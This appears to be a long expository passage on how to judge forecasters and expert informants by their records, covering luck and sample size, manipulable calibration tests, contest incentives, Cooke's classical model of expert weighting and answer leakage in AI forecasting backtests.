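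Simulations give similar results. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* compared an imaginary forecaster who knew the true probabilities with rivals who made random errors. Over 50 questions, the perfect forecaster lost to the worst rival about 8% of the time and to a rival with half as much random error about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the difference was statistically significant less than half the time. A reader replied that the top 20 forecasters in a recent tournament had differed by about 0.05 on average, so real differences may be large enough to detect sooner. That is possible, but luck also contributed to the gaps between those 20 people, so the gaps overstate the differences in skill.

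An evaluator who has to choose between two informants today should still choose the one with the better score. In Aldous's simulation of 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points outscored one who was typically off by 15 about three times in four. A short record can be good enough to choose by when a wrong choice would do little harm, even if it doesn't prove which informant is better.

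These calculations assume that each question is a fresh test. Suppose an informant forecasts every year for ten years whether each of ten countries will go into recession. That makes 100 questions, but a single oil shock could settle all ten in one year. If the score differences within a year have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of questions is:

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

An informant who foresaw an oil shock, and so answered ten related questions correctly, deserves credit for only one good forecast. An evaluator learns more from questions spread over several subjects and periods than from the same number about one crisis.

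Some informants are wrong so rarely that the evaluator has no errors to count. Suppose she checks 300 of a chatbot's answers about drug doses and finds them all correct. If the true error rate were 1% or higher, the chance of this result would be at most about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so she can be reasonably confident that the rate is no more than about 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n answers without an error. Thirty answers without an error give an upper limit of nearly 10%, and an evaluator who needs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 must check about 30,000 and find no errors. If she finds one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. These limits hold only if the checked answers are a random sample of the kind she will rely on.

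### Picking the best of many

Suppose 1,000 people each call 100 coin tosses. They get 50 right on average, but the best of them will probably get about 66. Each person has roughly a one in a thousand chance of doing that well by luck, so with 1,000 people calling, someone is likely to. Over the next 100 tosses, the champion can expect to get about 50 right. Somebody who saw only the champion's record might conclude that the champion can foresee coin tosses, which would be reasonable if nobody else had been calling them.

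Most forecasting records reflect both skill and luck, so the leaders in one period fall only part of the way back to the average in the next, an effect called regression to the mean. If scores have the same spread in both periods, the evaluator can estimate how much of a lead will last by multiplying it by the correlation between the two sets of scores. With a correlation of 0.45, someone who finishes two standard deviations above the average can expect to finish 0.9 standard deviations above it next time.

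The winner of a large forecasting tournament may not be one of the best forecasters. Aldous simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, so their scores were close. Slightly worse contestants missed the true probabilities in different directions, and some happened to miss in the direction of what occurred.

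This result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave everyone errors of at least 15 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, but they still won less often than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, whereas real people read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes. An evaluator should therefore treat a first-place finish as a reason to test the forecaster further.

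The best way to tell skill from luck is to pick the top scorers on one set of questions and judge them only by how they do on a fresh set. The Good Judgment Project did something close to this when it chose the top 2% of its forecasters each season as superforecasters, and they stayed highly accurate in later seasons. By then they were also working in elite teams, so their later results don't measure individual skill alone.

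### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

Himmelstein and colleagues measured how much individual accuracy persists over time in two seasons of a forecasting tournament. They split each season's questions into those that resolved earlier and those that resolved later, and compared each person's accuracy on the two sets. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40 among 326 volunteers in 2018, depending on the scoring method, and between 0.54 and 0.66 among 547 paid participants in 2019. The paid participants answered about 55 questions each, compared with 14 for the volunteers. This probably explains part of the difference in correlation, because longer records contain less noise.

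Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split the questions of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters into two halves and found a correlation of 0.74 between forecasters' scores on each half. The correlation between scores from one season to the next was only about 0.45. One likely reason for the gap is that random halves cover the same months, so someone whose general outlook happened to suit that year's events does well on both. The lower figure is the better guide for an evaluator who wants to know how an informant will do next year.

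Past accuracy is useful surprisingly early. In both tournament seasons that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, people's past performance predicted their later accuracy better than intelligence and knowledge tests did once 20 questions had resolved. For the volunteers, the most useful part of that performance was at first how many forecasts they had made, but accuracy became more informative after about 40 questions. Separating two similar forecasters still takes hundreds of questions, but a short record is enough to identify many of the very bad forecasters in a crowd of volunteers.

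When few questions have resolved, the evaluator can use other signs. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested several on the Good Judgment Project data:

| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| Changes forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changes forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | About 0 |
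| Self-rated expertise | 0 |

Closeness to the crowd is a sign of skill because the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. The evaluator can measure it before any question resolves, as long as the informant answers without seeing the crowd's forecast. But she can't use it to identify an informant who is right when everyone else is wrong, which may be the kind she most wants to find. The people in these studies were mostly amateurs answering questions about politics and economics, so the figures may not hold for engineers or doctors forecasting in their own fields.

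### One spectacular hit

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that one famous success, such as predicting a stock market crash, can be a sign of poor judgment, even though people often trust an informant because of it. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. According to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's university, NYU Stern, people who overreact to a few signals predict such events more often, so they are more likely to have predicted the one that happened.

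For example, suppose a profession has 80 careful forecasters and 20 reckless ones. In a year when the market crashes, 5% of the careful forecasters and half of the reckless ones have predicted it, which is 4 careful forecasters and 10 reckless ones. So 71% of the people celebrated for foreseeing the crash are reckless, although only 20% of the profession is.

Denrell and Fang support the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published in the *Wall Street Journal*. Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) reports that the newspaper forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Conventional wisdom can still be wrong about the next crash, and some people who predict extreme events do know something that others don't.

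A second success is not always independent evidence of skill. A fund manager who got lucky once attracts money and talented staff, which make the next success easier. *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2023) shows that this effect changes how much a good or bad result reveals about competence.

An evaluator can distinguish a careful forecaster from a reckless one by asking for all of their crash predictions, including the ones that failed. Suppose reckless forecasters predict a crash in 50% of crash years and 40% of ordinary years, while careful ones predict a crash in 5% of crash years and 0.5% of ordinary years. A reckless forecaster's warning then has a likelihood ratio of 50/40, or 1.25, and a careful forecaster's has a ratio of 5/0.5, or 10. If crashes happen in 5% of years, a reckless warning raises the probability of a crash to about 6%, and a careful warning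 raises it to about 34%.

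## How an uninformed or dishonest informant can earn a good record

The calculations so far assume that informants report what they believe. But an informant who knows the evaluator's test can choose forecasts to pass it, and economists have found that this often requires no knowledge of the subject.

### Passing a calibration test

Suppose an evaluator checks only whether a forecaster's average forecast matches how often it rained. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that passes this test in any climate. The forecaster keeps a running total of its forecasts minus the number of rainy days. It forecasts a 50% chance of rain when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. After the first day, this means forecasting the same weather as the day before. The total stays within 0.5 of zero, so after 100 days the average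 forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain.

A real calibration test is harder to pass because it checks the days that received each forecast separately, and it may often have been dry on the days when this forecaster gave a 100% chance of rain. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass that test too, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

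Forecasting can be modelled as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster will then be badly calibrated however long the game lasts. If the forecaster randomises, for example between 40% and 50%, the opponent can no longer be sure which forecast to discredit.

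In *Calibration*, a survey of the research that followed, Foster and Vohra (2011) explain why randomising is enough. If the opponent had to reveal its plan, including any dice it would roll, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, state it to the nearest 10%, and be well calibrated over a long record. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that a forecaster who may randomise can do just as well without seeing the plan. So one random method works against every plan, and therefore in any weather. Hart (2022) shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most 0.1.

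An informant rarely needs such an elaborate strategy. Ana was perfectly calibrated when she gave the historical frequency of rain every day, and doing this can even produce a lower calibration error than stating the true chances. Suppose an expert knows the true chance of rain on each of 100 days: 5% on ten of them, 15% on another ten, and so on up to 95%. If she states these chances, her expected calibration error is about 0.017, because ten days are too few for the frequency of rain to match each forecast closely. An informant who says 50% every day has an expected error of about 0.0017. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds that every earlier measure of calibration has this flaw. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly, with an expected score of 0.17 for the expert and 0.25 for the other informant.

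An informant who knows the subject can mislead and still be well calibrated. Suppose a broker knows which 30 of 100 new companies will succeed, and his client invests whenever the broker puts the chance of success at 50% or more. If he is honest, he sells 30 investments. If he instead says 50% for the 30 good companies and for 30 of the bad ones, and 0% for the other 40, he sells 60. He is still perfectly calibrated, because half of the companies he puts at 50% succeed and none of those he puts at 0% do. His Brier score is 0.15, which is better than the 0.21 of someone who says 30% every time. The record correctly shows that he knows something, but it doesn't show how much he is holding back. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses how much an expert can gain this way while still passing a calibration test.

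### Why a cleverer test does not help

The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant informant can pass any test with two properties: it gives a verdict after a finite time, and a true expert, who knows the real probabilities, almost always passes it, whatever those probabilities are. If true experts pass with a probability of at least 95%, for example, some way of choosing forecasts at random also passes with at least that probability, no matter what happens.

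The proof uses the minimax theorem again, but a one-day test illustrates the idea. Any probability of rain could be a true expert's forecast, and one day's weather can't refute most of those forecasts. A test that almost never fails a true expert must therefore pass nearly everyone. Longer tests provide more evidence, but they must also allow for experts with far more complicated theories.

Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra point out that the informant can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and that such a mixture has the same two properties. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that the result also holds when the evaluator has unlimited data, as long as the test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts the informant actually made.

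*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of a test that an ignorant informant can pass. The evaluator has a benchmark that gives a probability to every possible sequence of rainy and dry days over n days. The informant announces its own probabilities, and passes if it gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark did. An ignorant informant can start with the benchmark's probabilities, pick one sequence at random, lower its probability to zero, and raise all the others in proportion. It then fails only if the sequence it picked occurs. There are 2ⁿ sequences, so it passes with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, whichever sequence occurs.

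If the benchmark treats rain as a coin toss, each of the eight possible three-day sequences has a probability of 1/8. The informant gives zero to, say, rain-rain-dry and 1/7 to each of the other seven, and passes seven times in eight. Over ten days, the same method fails only once in 1,024 times.

However, the informant barely beats the benchmark. After ten days, the probability it gave to what happened is only 1.001 times the benchmark's. The evaluator could require a ratio of 20. If the benchmark is right about the weather, no method of forecasting has more than a 5% chance of reaching that ratio, because the ratio's expected value is 1. A true expert who agrees with the benchmark would fail too, so the theorem no longer applies. Failing such an expert is usually acceptable, since an evaluator has little use for an informant who cannot improve on a benchmark she already has.

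### The escapes and what they cost

Pomatto's own solution is to restrict in advance which worlds count as possible, and to reject any forecast that doesn't fit one of them. Suppose everyone agrees that a gambling machine has one of 100 settings, and that a few thousand plays would show which. The informant must name the setting before play begins. An expert names the right one, but no method of guessing guarantees an ignorant informant more than a 1% chance of being right, whichever setting is in use. The informant can't hedge by forecasting the average of all the settings, because the average isn't one of the 100. The drawback is that if the machine is broken and follows none of the settings, an expert who knows this will also fail.

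Another way to catch ignorant informants is to demand their whole theory at the start, including forecasts for situations that never arise, such as the chance of rain on Thursday if Tuesday is wet and Wednesday dry. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) shows that such a test can work without restricting which worlds are possible. But a full theory of 20 days of rain contains more than a million forecasts. No person could write them all down, although the owner of a forecasting program could hand over the program. Foster and Vohra add that an ignorant informant may take an extremely long time to fail this type of test.

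The most practical way around this problem is to compare informants. *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two informants knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. The evaluator multiplies together the probabilities each informant gave to what happened and picks the informant with the larger product, who also has the better log score. Suppose one informant correctly gives the likelier outcome of every question an 80% chance, while the other always says 50%. If the likelier outcome occurs on 24 of 30 questions, the informed one's product is more than 300 times as large. An ignorant informant can't plan around this test because it doesn't know what its rival knows.

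Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking each informant's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Consider the months in which one economist puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40% and another puts it at 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the disagreement continues, at least one economist will fail the test. A true expert always passes in the long run. But the test is slow. After 100 such months, or more than eight years, the standard error of the frequency is about five percentage points, so the ten-point disagreement is only about two standard errors.

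These guarantees assume that at least one of the informants being compared is informed. According to Foster and Vohra, Olszewski and Sandroni later proved that if every informant is ignorant, they can still pass a comparative test that almost never fails a true expert, even without coordinating their forecasts. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of their test, which two ignorant informants can both pass only in exceptional circumstances. However, this version fails some true experts, and informants who collude can beat it.

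Another approach is to penalise wrong predictions. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) define an expert as someone who can find things out, unlike a charlatan. They consider a contract that pays the informant a fee but imposes a penalty if the outcome the informant called least likely occurs. Suppose a drug trial will either succeed or fail, the fee is $450 and the penalty is $1,000. A charlatan who thinks the odds are even expects to lose $50 by signing. An expert with the same belief can run a $50 pilot study that cuts the risk of the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, and so expects to gain $25. The contract deters only charlatans who recognise their ignorance, because one who is wrongly sure of the result will still sign. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to experts can deter charlatans with every possible belief.

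### Which results matter in practice

The general theorem guarantees that an ignorant informant can pass even if an enemy controls the outcomes, but it doesn't provide an easy way to do so. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant informant could pass only by factoring large numbers, a task whose difficulty many commercial codes depend on. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator rules out no pattern in advance, but a hospital checking a doctor's forecasts already knows a lot about how patients recover.

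Some of the later results are even less relevant to practice. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends the impossibility to tests that use an infinite record, which no evaluator will have. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an ignorant informant fails in all but a "small" set of worlds, but they mean small in a topological sense, so an evaluator can't infer from this how probable those worlds are.

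An uninformed informant can appear well calibrated even over a short record, sometimes simply by repeating the historical frequency, so an evaluator should never rely on calibration alone. Proper scores are much harder to exploit when she uses them to compare informants on the same questions. But a good score does not prove that an informant knows the true probabilities, because the questions may have been easy.

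### Contests that reward only the winners

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the informant wants the best expected score, and many informants want to come first instead. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and faces a rival who will say 90%. If she honestly says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95%, she wins whenever it happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80%.

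In 2017 the winner of a basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a data science website, explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question contest in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others. When she answered honestly, she finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, compared with nearly 10% by chance. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, the most successful group was skilled forecasters who answered 0% or 100% at random on the question they thought closest to 50%. Honest skilled forecasters reached the top five less often than unskilled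 ones.

More questions reduce the incentive to exaggerate, but they don't always make honesty the best strategy. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that a forecaster who is far ahead should report probabilities closer to 50% than she believes. Suppose she knows that each of many events is 90% likely, while her rivals always say 50%. If she says 90%, she beats them on the Brier score as long as more than 70% of the events happen. If she says 70%, she needs only more than 60% to happen, so her lead is safer even though her average score is worse. With 32 events she would win more than 99% of the time either way, so she has much less reason to hedge than a trailing forecaster has to gamble.

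A contest can also distort forecasts through a flaw in its scoring. Sempere and Lawsen found one in Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, which averaged Brier scores over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise won't happen, but the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the average covers only those two weeks. If it doesn't, the two weeks make up only 2/52 of the average. A forecaster who says q at first and 0% afterwards therefore expects a score of:

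0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

This is lowest when q is 74%, even though the forecaster believes the probability is 10%. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem, and that the platform its superforecasters used had a proper scoring rule.

Organisers can restore honesty by awarding the prize through a lottery in which better scores bring better chances. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without some randomness always gives forecasters a strict reason to be truthful. One of their designs holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, this design almost always picks the most accurate forecaster. But forecasters may care less about the prize money than about the fame of a high rank, and they can enter many contests and advertise only the ones that went well. An evaluator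 considering a contest winner should ask for the results of every contest that person has entered.

### Honest until it pays to lie

A dishonest informant can also build a good record by telling the truth. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an informant whose motives are uncertain. The informant becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then gain by exploiting that reputation.

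Suppose a financial adviser earns $10,000 a year from a client who trusts him, and he values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. His future income from her is worth $90,000 to him. If he is an opportunist, he will tell the truth whenever a lie would earn him less than that. Over ten years he gives her 50 honest tips, and a lie would have earned him at most $5,000 on any of them. Then he recommends a property deal that pays him a secret commission of $150,000.

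The client originally thought it 80% likely that the adviser was always honest and 20% likely that he was an opportunist. Either kind of adviser would have given her 50 honest tips, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves those probabilities unchanged. If she treated the tips as a random sample of his behaviour, she would estimate by the rule of three that he lies at most 6% of the time, but the chance that he would lie about a deal this profitable is still 20%. The temptation also grows as the relationship nears its end. If he plans to retire after one more year, his future income from her is worth only $9,000, and a much smaller commission would be enough to make an opportunist lie.

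Lies are harder to detect in fields where honest informants are often wrong. Suppose honest analysts are right 80% of the time. An equally skilled opportunist who says the opposite of what he believes on one question in 50 will be right 78.8% of the time. An evaluator would need about 4,400 answers before that difference reached two standard errors, and the opportunist can explain each lie she discovers as an honest mistake.

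She can do much better by sorting his answers by how much he stood to gain from lying. If a lie could have made him a large profit on ten of his past 500 answers, an honest analyst would have got about eight of those right and the opportunist about two. If there are no such answers in the record, she can limit what he could earn from any single lie, for example by investing in stages or delaying his commission until the results are in.

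Some informants have good records only because a risk hasn't yet materialised. Foster and Vohra describe how fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the possibility of a huge loss. A fund that makes steady profits but has a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of a flawless ten-year record. An investor who sees only the profits cannot distinguish it from a safe fund, so she needs to ask what could make it lose everything.

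## Testing with questions whose answers are already known

An evaluator who can't wait years for a track record can build a short one in an afternoon with seed questions. These are questions whose answers the evaluator knows, or will soon know, and the informant doesn't. For example, a hospital hiring a radiologist could show her 50 old scans from patients whose later diagnoses it knows. She can't skip the hard scans, and the hospital sees her misses as well as her false alarms. The test can still go wrong if the informant knows something about the answers without the evaluator realizing it, or if the evaluator is mistaken about some of them.

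### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts use seed questions when they need experts to estimate something nobody can measure. Roger Cooke developed the classical model for this purpose in the 1980s. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call it the best-known method that scores experts before combining their answers, and a fairly demanding one.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate the method with a study of what invasive species brought by ships had cost the US side of the Great Lakes. Nobody can observe the lakes as they would have been without those species, so the researchers asked nine experts. The method has five steps.

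1. Write the seed questions. The Great Lakes team wrote 13, alongside the 41 questions it really wanted answered. They covered quantities such as the weight of fish caught commercially in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published.
2. Ask for ranges. For each quantity the expert gives three numbers, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The outer two form a 90% interval.
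3. Compute a calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by bad luck.
4. Compute an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals.
5. Multiply the two scores and weight each expert's answers by the product.

Ten 90% intervals should miss one true value on average. A well-calibrated expert will miss three or more about 7% of the time, and four or more about 1% of the time. An expert whose intervals catch only 4 of 10 true values has missed six, and a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about 1.5 times in 10,000:

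P(6 or more misses) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 10, ≈ 0.00015

The full calibration score also takes the middle number into account. The expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares over N seed questions, then:

Calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

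Here χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge how far counts differ from expectation by chance. If all ten of an expert's intervals contain the true value but her middle number is always too low, she scores only about 0.001.

An expert could catch nearly every true value by giving uselessly wide intervals, so the information score compares them with the whole range of plausible values:

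Information score = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the fraction of the whole range that each part covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 25, 50 and 75 scores 0.37, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The table applies the method to three imaginary experts, using the simpler calibration score that only counts misses.

| Expert | Misses in 10 | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
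|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 1 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 75% |
| Gita | 3 | 0.07 | 1.15 | 0.08 | 25% |
| Hugo | 6 | 0.00015 | 1.15 | 0.0002 | 0.05% |

Hugo's intervals are as narrow as Gita's, but this can't make up for his misses, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. In practice the analyst also sets a minimum calibration score and gives experts below it no weight. She chooses the minimum that makes the combined answer do best on the seed questions.

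Only two of the nine Great Lakes experts received any weight. The nine calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. A simple average of all nine scored 0.04, and the weighted combination scored 0.93. Both gave similar middle estimates of the damage, but the simple average's 90% intervals were about a third wider.

Many experts are poorly calibrated. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of 516 experts in 49 studies had calibration scores above the usual 5% threshold. Asking colleagues to identify the good ones doesn't seem to help. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which peer ratings matched experience and publications but not performance.

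### Do the weights work on new questions?

The Great Lakes comparison overstates how well the weights perform, because the researchers judged them on the same 13 questions they had used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method does on other questions, and Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. The answers to the real questions seldom become known, so researchers use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them.

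Clemen held back one question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. A result at least that good would occur by chance 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that holding back one question at a time is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads five times in ten. The two experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. But if the tester holds back a tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, and the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance on the missing toss. Holding back a head likewise gives heads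 only a 32% chance, so the combination does badly on every toss.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later expanded the set to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the studies were independent, luck would produce that result about once in 5 million tries, but some covered the same subject, so the real odds are less extreme. Cooke helped write both papers and is defending his own method, but the older data are public, so other researchers can check the result. Eggstaff and colleagues, using an earlier set of studies, found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62.

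The advantage of weighting comes from narrower intervals. In the 49 studies, the weighted combinations had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the held-back questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid true answers falling outside the intervals might therefore prefer equal weights.

The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and the testers held back three questions in each split. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and for seven of them the weight swung between zero and 100% depending on which three questions the testers held back. The tests support weighting by performance, but an evaluator shouldn't read much into one expert's exact weight.

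Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, creating artificial experts who differed only by chance, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If real experts also differed only by chance, the average calibration score of a real panel should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which shows that some experts really were better than others across the seed questions. This doesn't prove that they were also better on the questions the studies were meant to answer.

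Clemen asked whether the method gives experts a reason to be honest on each question. It does so only over a long series. An expert who gives huge intervals on nine questions and a tiny, wrong one on the tenth will capture exactly 90% of the true answers, though the information score limits how much the expert can gain this way. The calibration score also treats seed questions as independent, so one mistake that makes several related answers wrong counts several times. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

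The method also works on groups of language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness. The weights helped most when a model was unreliable in only one subject, because the evaluator could ignore that model on that subject and still use it on others.

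### Why a controlled test and a field record can disagree

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court had to decide how to judge a drug-detection dog's reliability. A Florida police officer had stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and the officer's dog, Aldo, signalled drugs at the driver's door. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. He later stopped Harris again, and Aldo signalled at the same door, but the officer found nothing of interest.

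Florida's highest court had ruled that the police must produce the dog's field record, including how often it had signalled when there were no drugs. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that field records can mislead. If a dog misses drugs in a car, the officer doesn't search the car, so nobody records the mistake. If the dog signals and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may be well hidden, or the dog may have smelled traces of drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the trainers know which cars contain drugs, so they can count both misses and false signals.

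Even an accurate field record can look much worse than a test result. Suppose a dog is right about 95% of cars with drugs and 95% of cars without them, both in tests and on the road. It sniffs 1,000 cars on the road, 40 of which contain drugs. It signals at 38 of those and at 48 of the other 960. The officers find drugs in 38 of 86 searches, or 44%, and never learn about the two cars the dog missed. Both figures are correct, but a trainer deciding whether the dog can smell drugs needs the 95%, while a driver who wants to know whether a signal justifies a search needs the 44%.

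Traces of old drugs complicate the resolution criteria. A dog's signal at an empty car may be correct if the question is whether it smelled drugs, but it is wrong if the question is whether the car contains drugs now. A test that uses only spotless cars will not show how often dogs signal at traces alone. The Court accepted that field records can sometimes be relevant, and that a defendant may argue that the test was too easy or that the officer cued the dog, perhaps unintentionally. An evaluator who knows the answers can cue a human informant in the same way.

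### How answers leak to an AI system

Hiding a known result is one way to create seed questions for an AI system. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) took tables of AI agents' success rates on cybersecurity tasks, hid one figure at a time and asked panels of language models to estimate it. On one benchmark, GPT-5.1's estimates correlated at 0.97 with the true figures. The panels could see the rest of the table, which narrows the answer a lot, but they still did much better than simple rules for filling the gap.

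Evaluators often test a model's forecasting with a backtest, asking it about past events as if they were still in the future. This gives them hundreds of results in a day, but it works only if the model knows nothing about what happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways the answers can leak to the model.

Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff date as a guide for users, but they don't guarantee that the model has no later information. Some cutoffs cover only the main training, and later rounds can add newer information. A company's standing instructions to its chatbot can also mention recent events.

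Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. What a model has learned is spread across billions of numbers, with no dated section that it could switch off. It may give a higher probability to an outcome it has read about, even if it never mentions the event. The evaluator also can't tell whether the model has followed the instruction. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit, but its first answer still wasn't evidence that it didn't know the date.

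**Search results.** Many AI forecasters search the web, and evaluators try to limit them to pages published before the test date. Publishers often update a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from before October 2024 about Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize that month, and got a page dated January that mentioned the prize. Search engines also rank old pages using what people care about now, so the choice of pages can be a hint even if every page is correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world famous only during the pandemic.

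**The choice of questions.** Suppose that in 2025 an evaluator backtests a model with the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have known in 2025 that the answer was yes. A model that knows the date of the test can therefore deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way.

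Questions written from old news stories are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a set was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set and gave it no news. It then got up to 80% of new four-choice questions right, when guessing would get 25%. On yes/no questions from two forecasting sites, where guessing would get 50%, the same kind of model got only 55% and 59%.

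### The AIA Forecaster's backtest and live test

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much leakage affected their own results in *AIA Forecaster*. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has several AI agents search the news and then combines their forecasts. In a backtest on 498 questions, it had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, a difference too small to rule out luck.

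Alur and colleagues had another language model read the search results and flag any that revealed later events. They then checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. It had flagged 81 results, of which only 16 were leaks, and cleared 421, of which 9 were leaks. They consider the model reliable when it clears a result, and 98% of those verdicts were correct. But that percentage is high mainly because leaks were rare, and the model missed 9 of the 25 in the sample.

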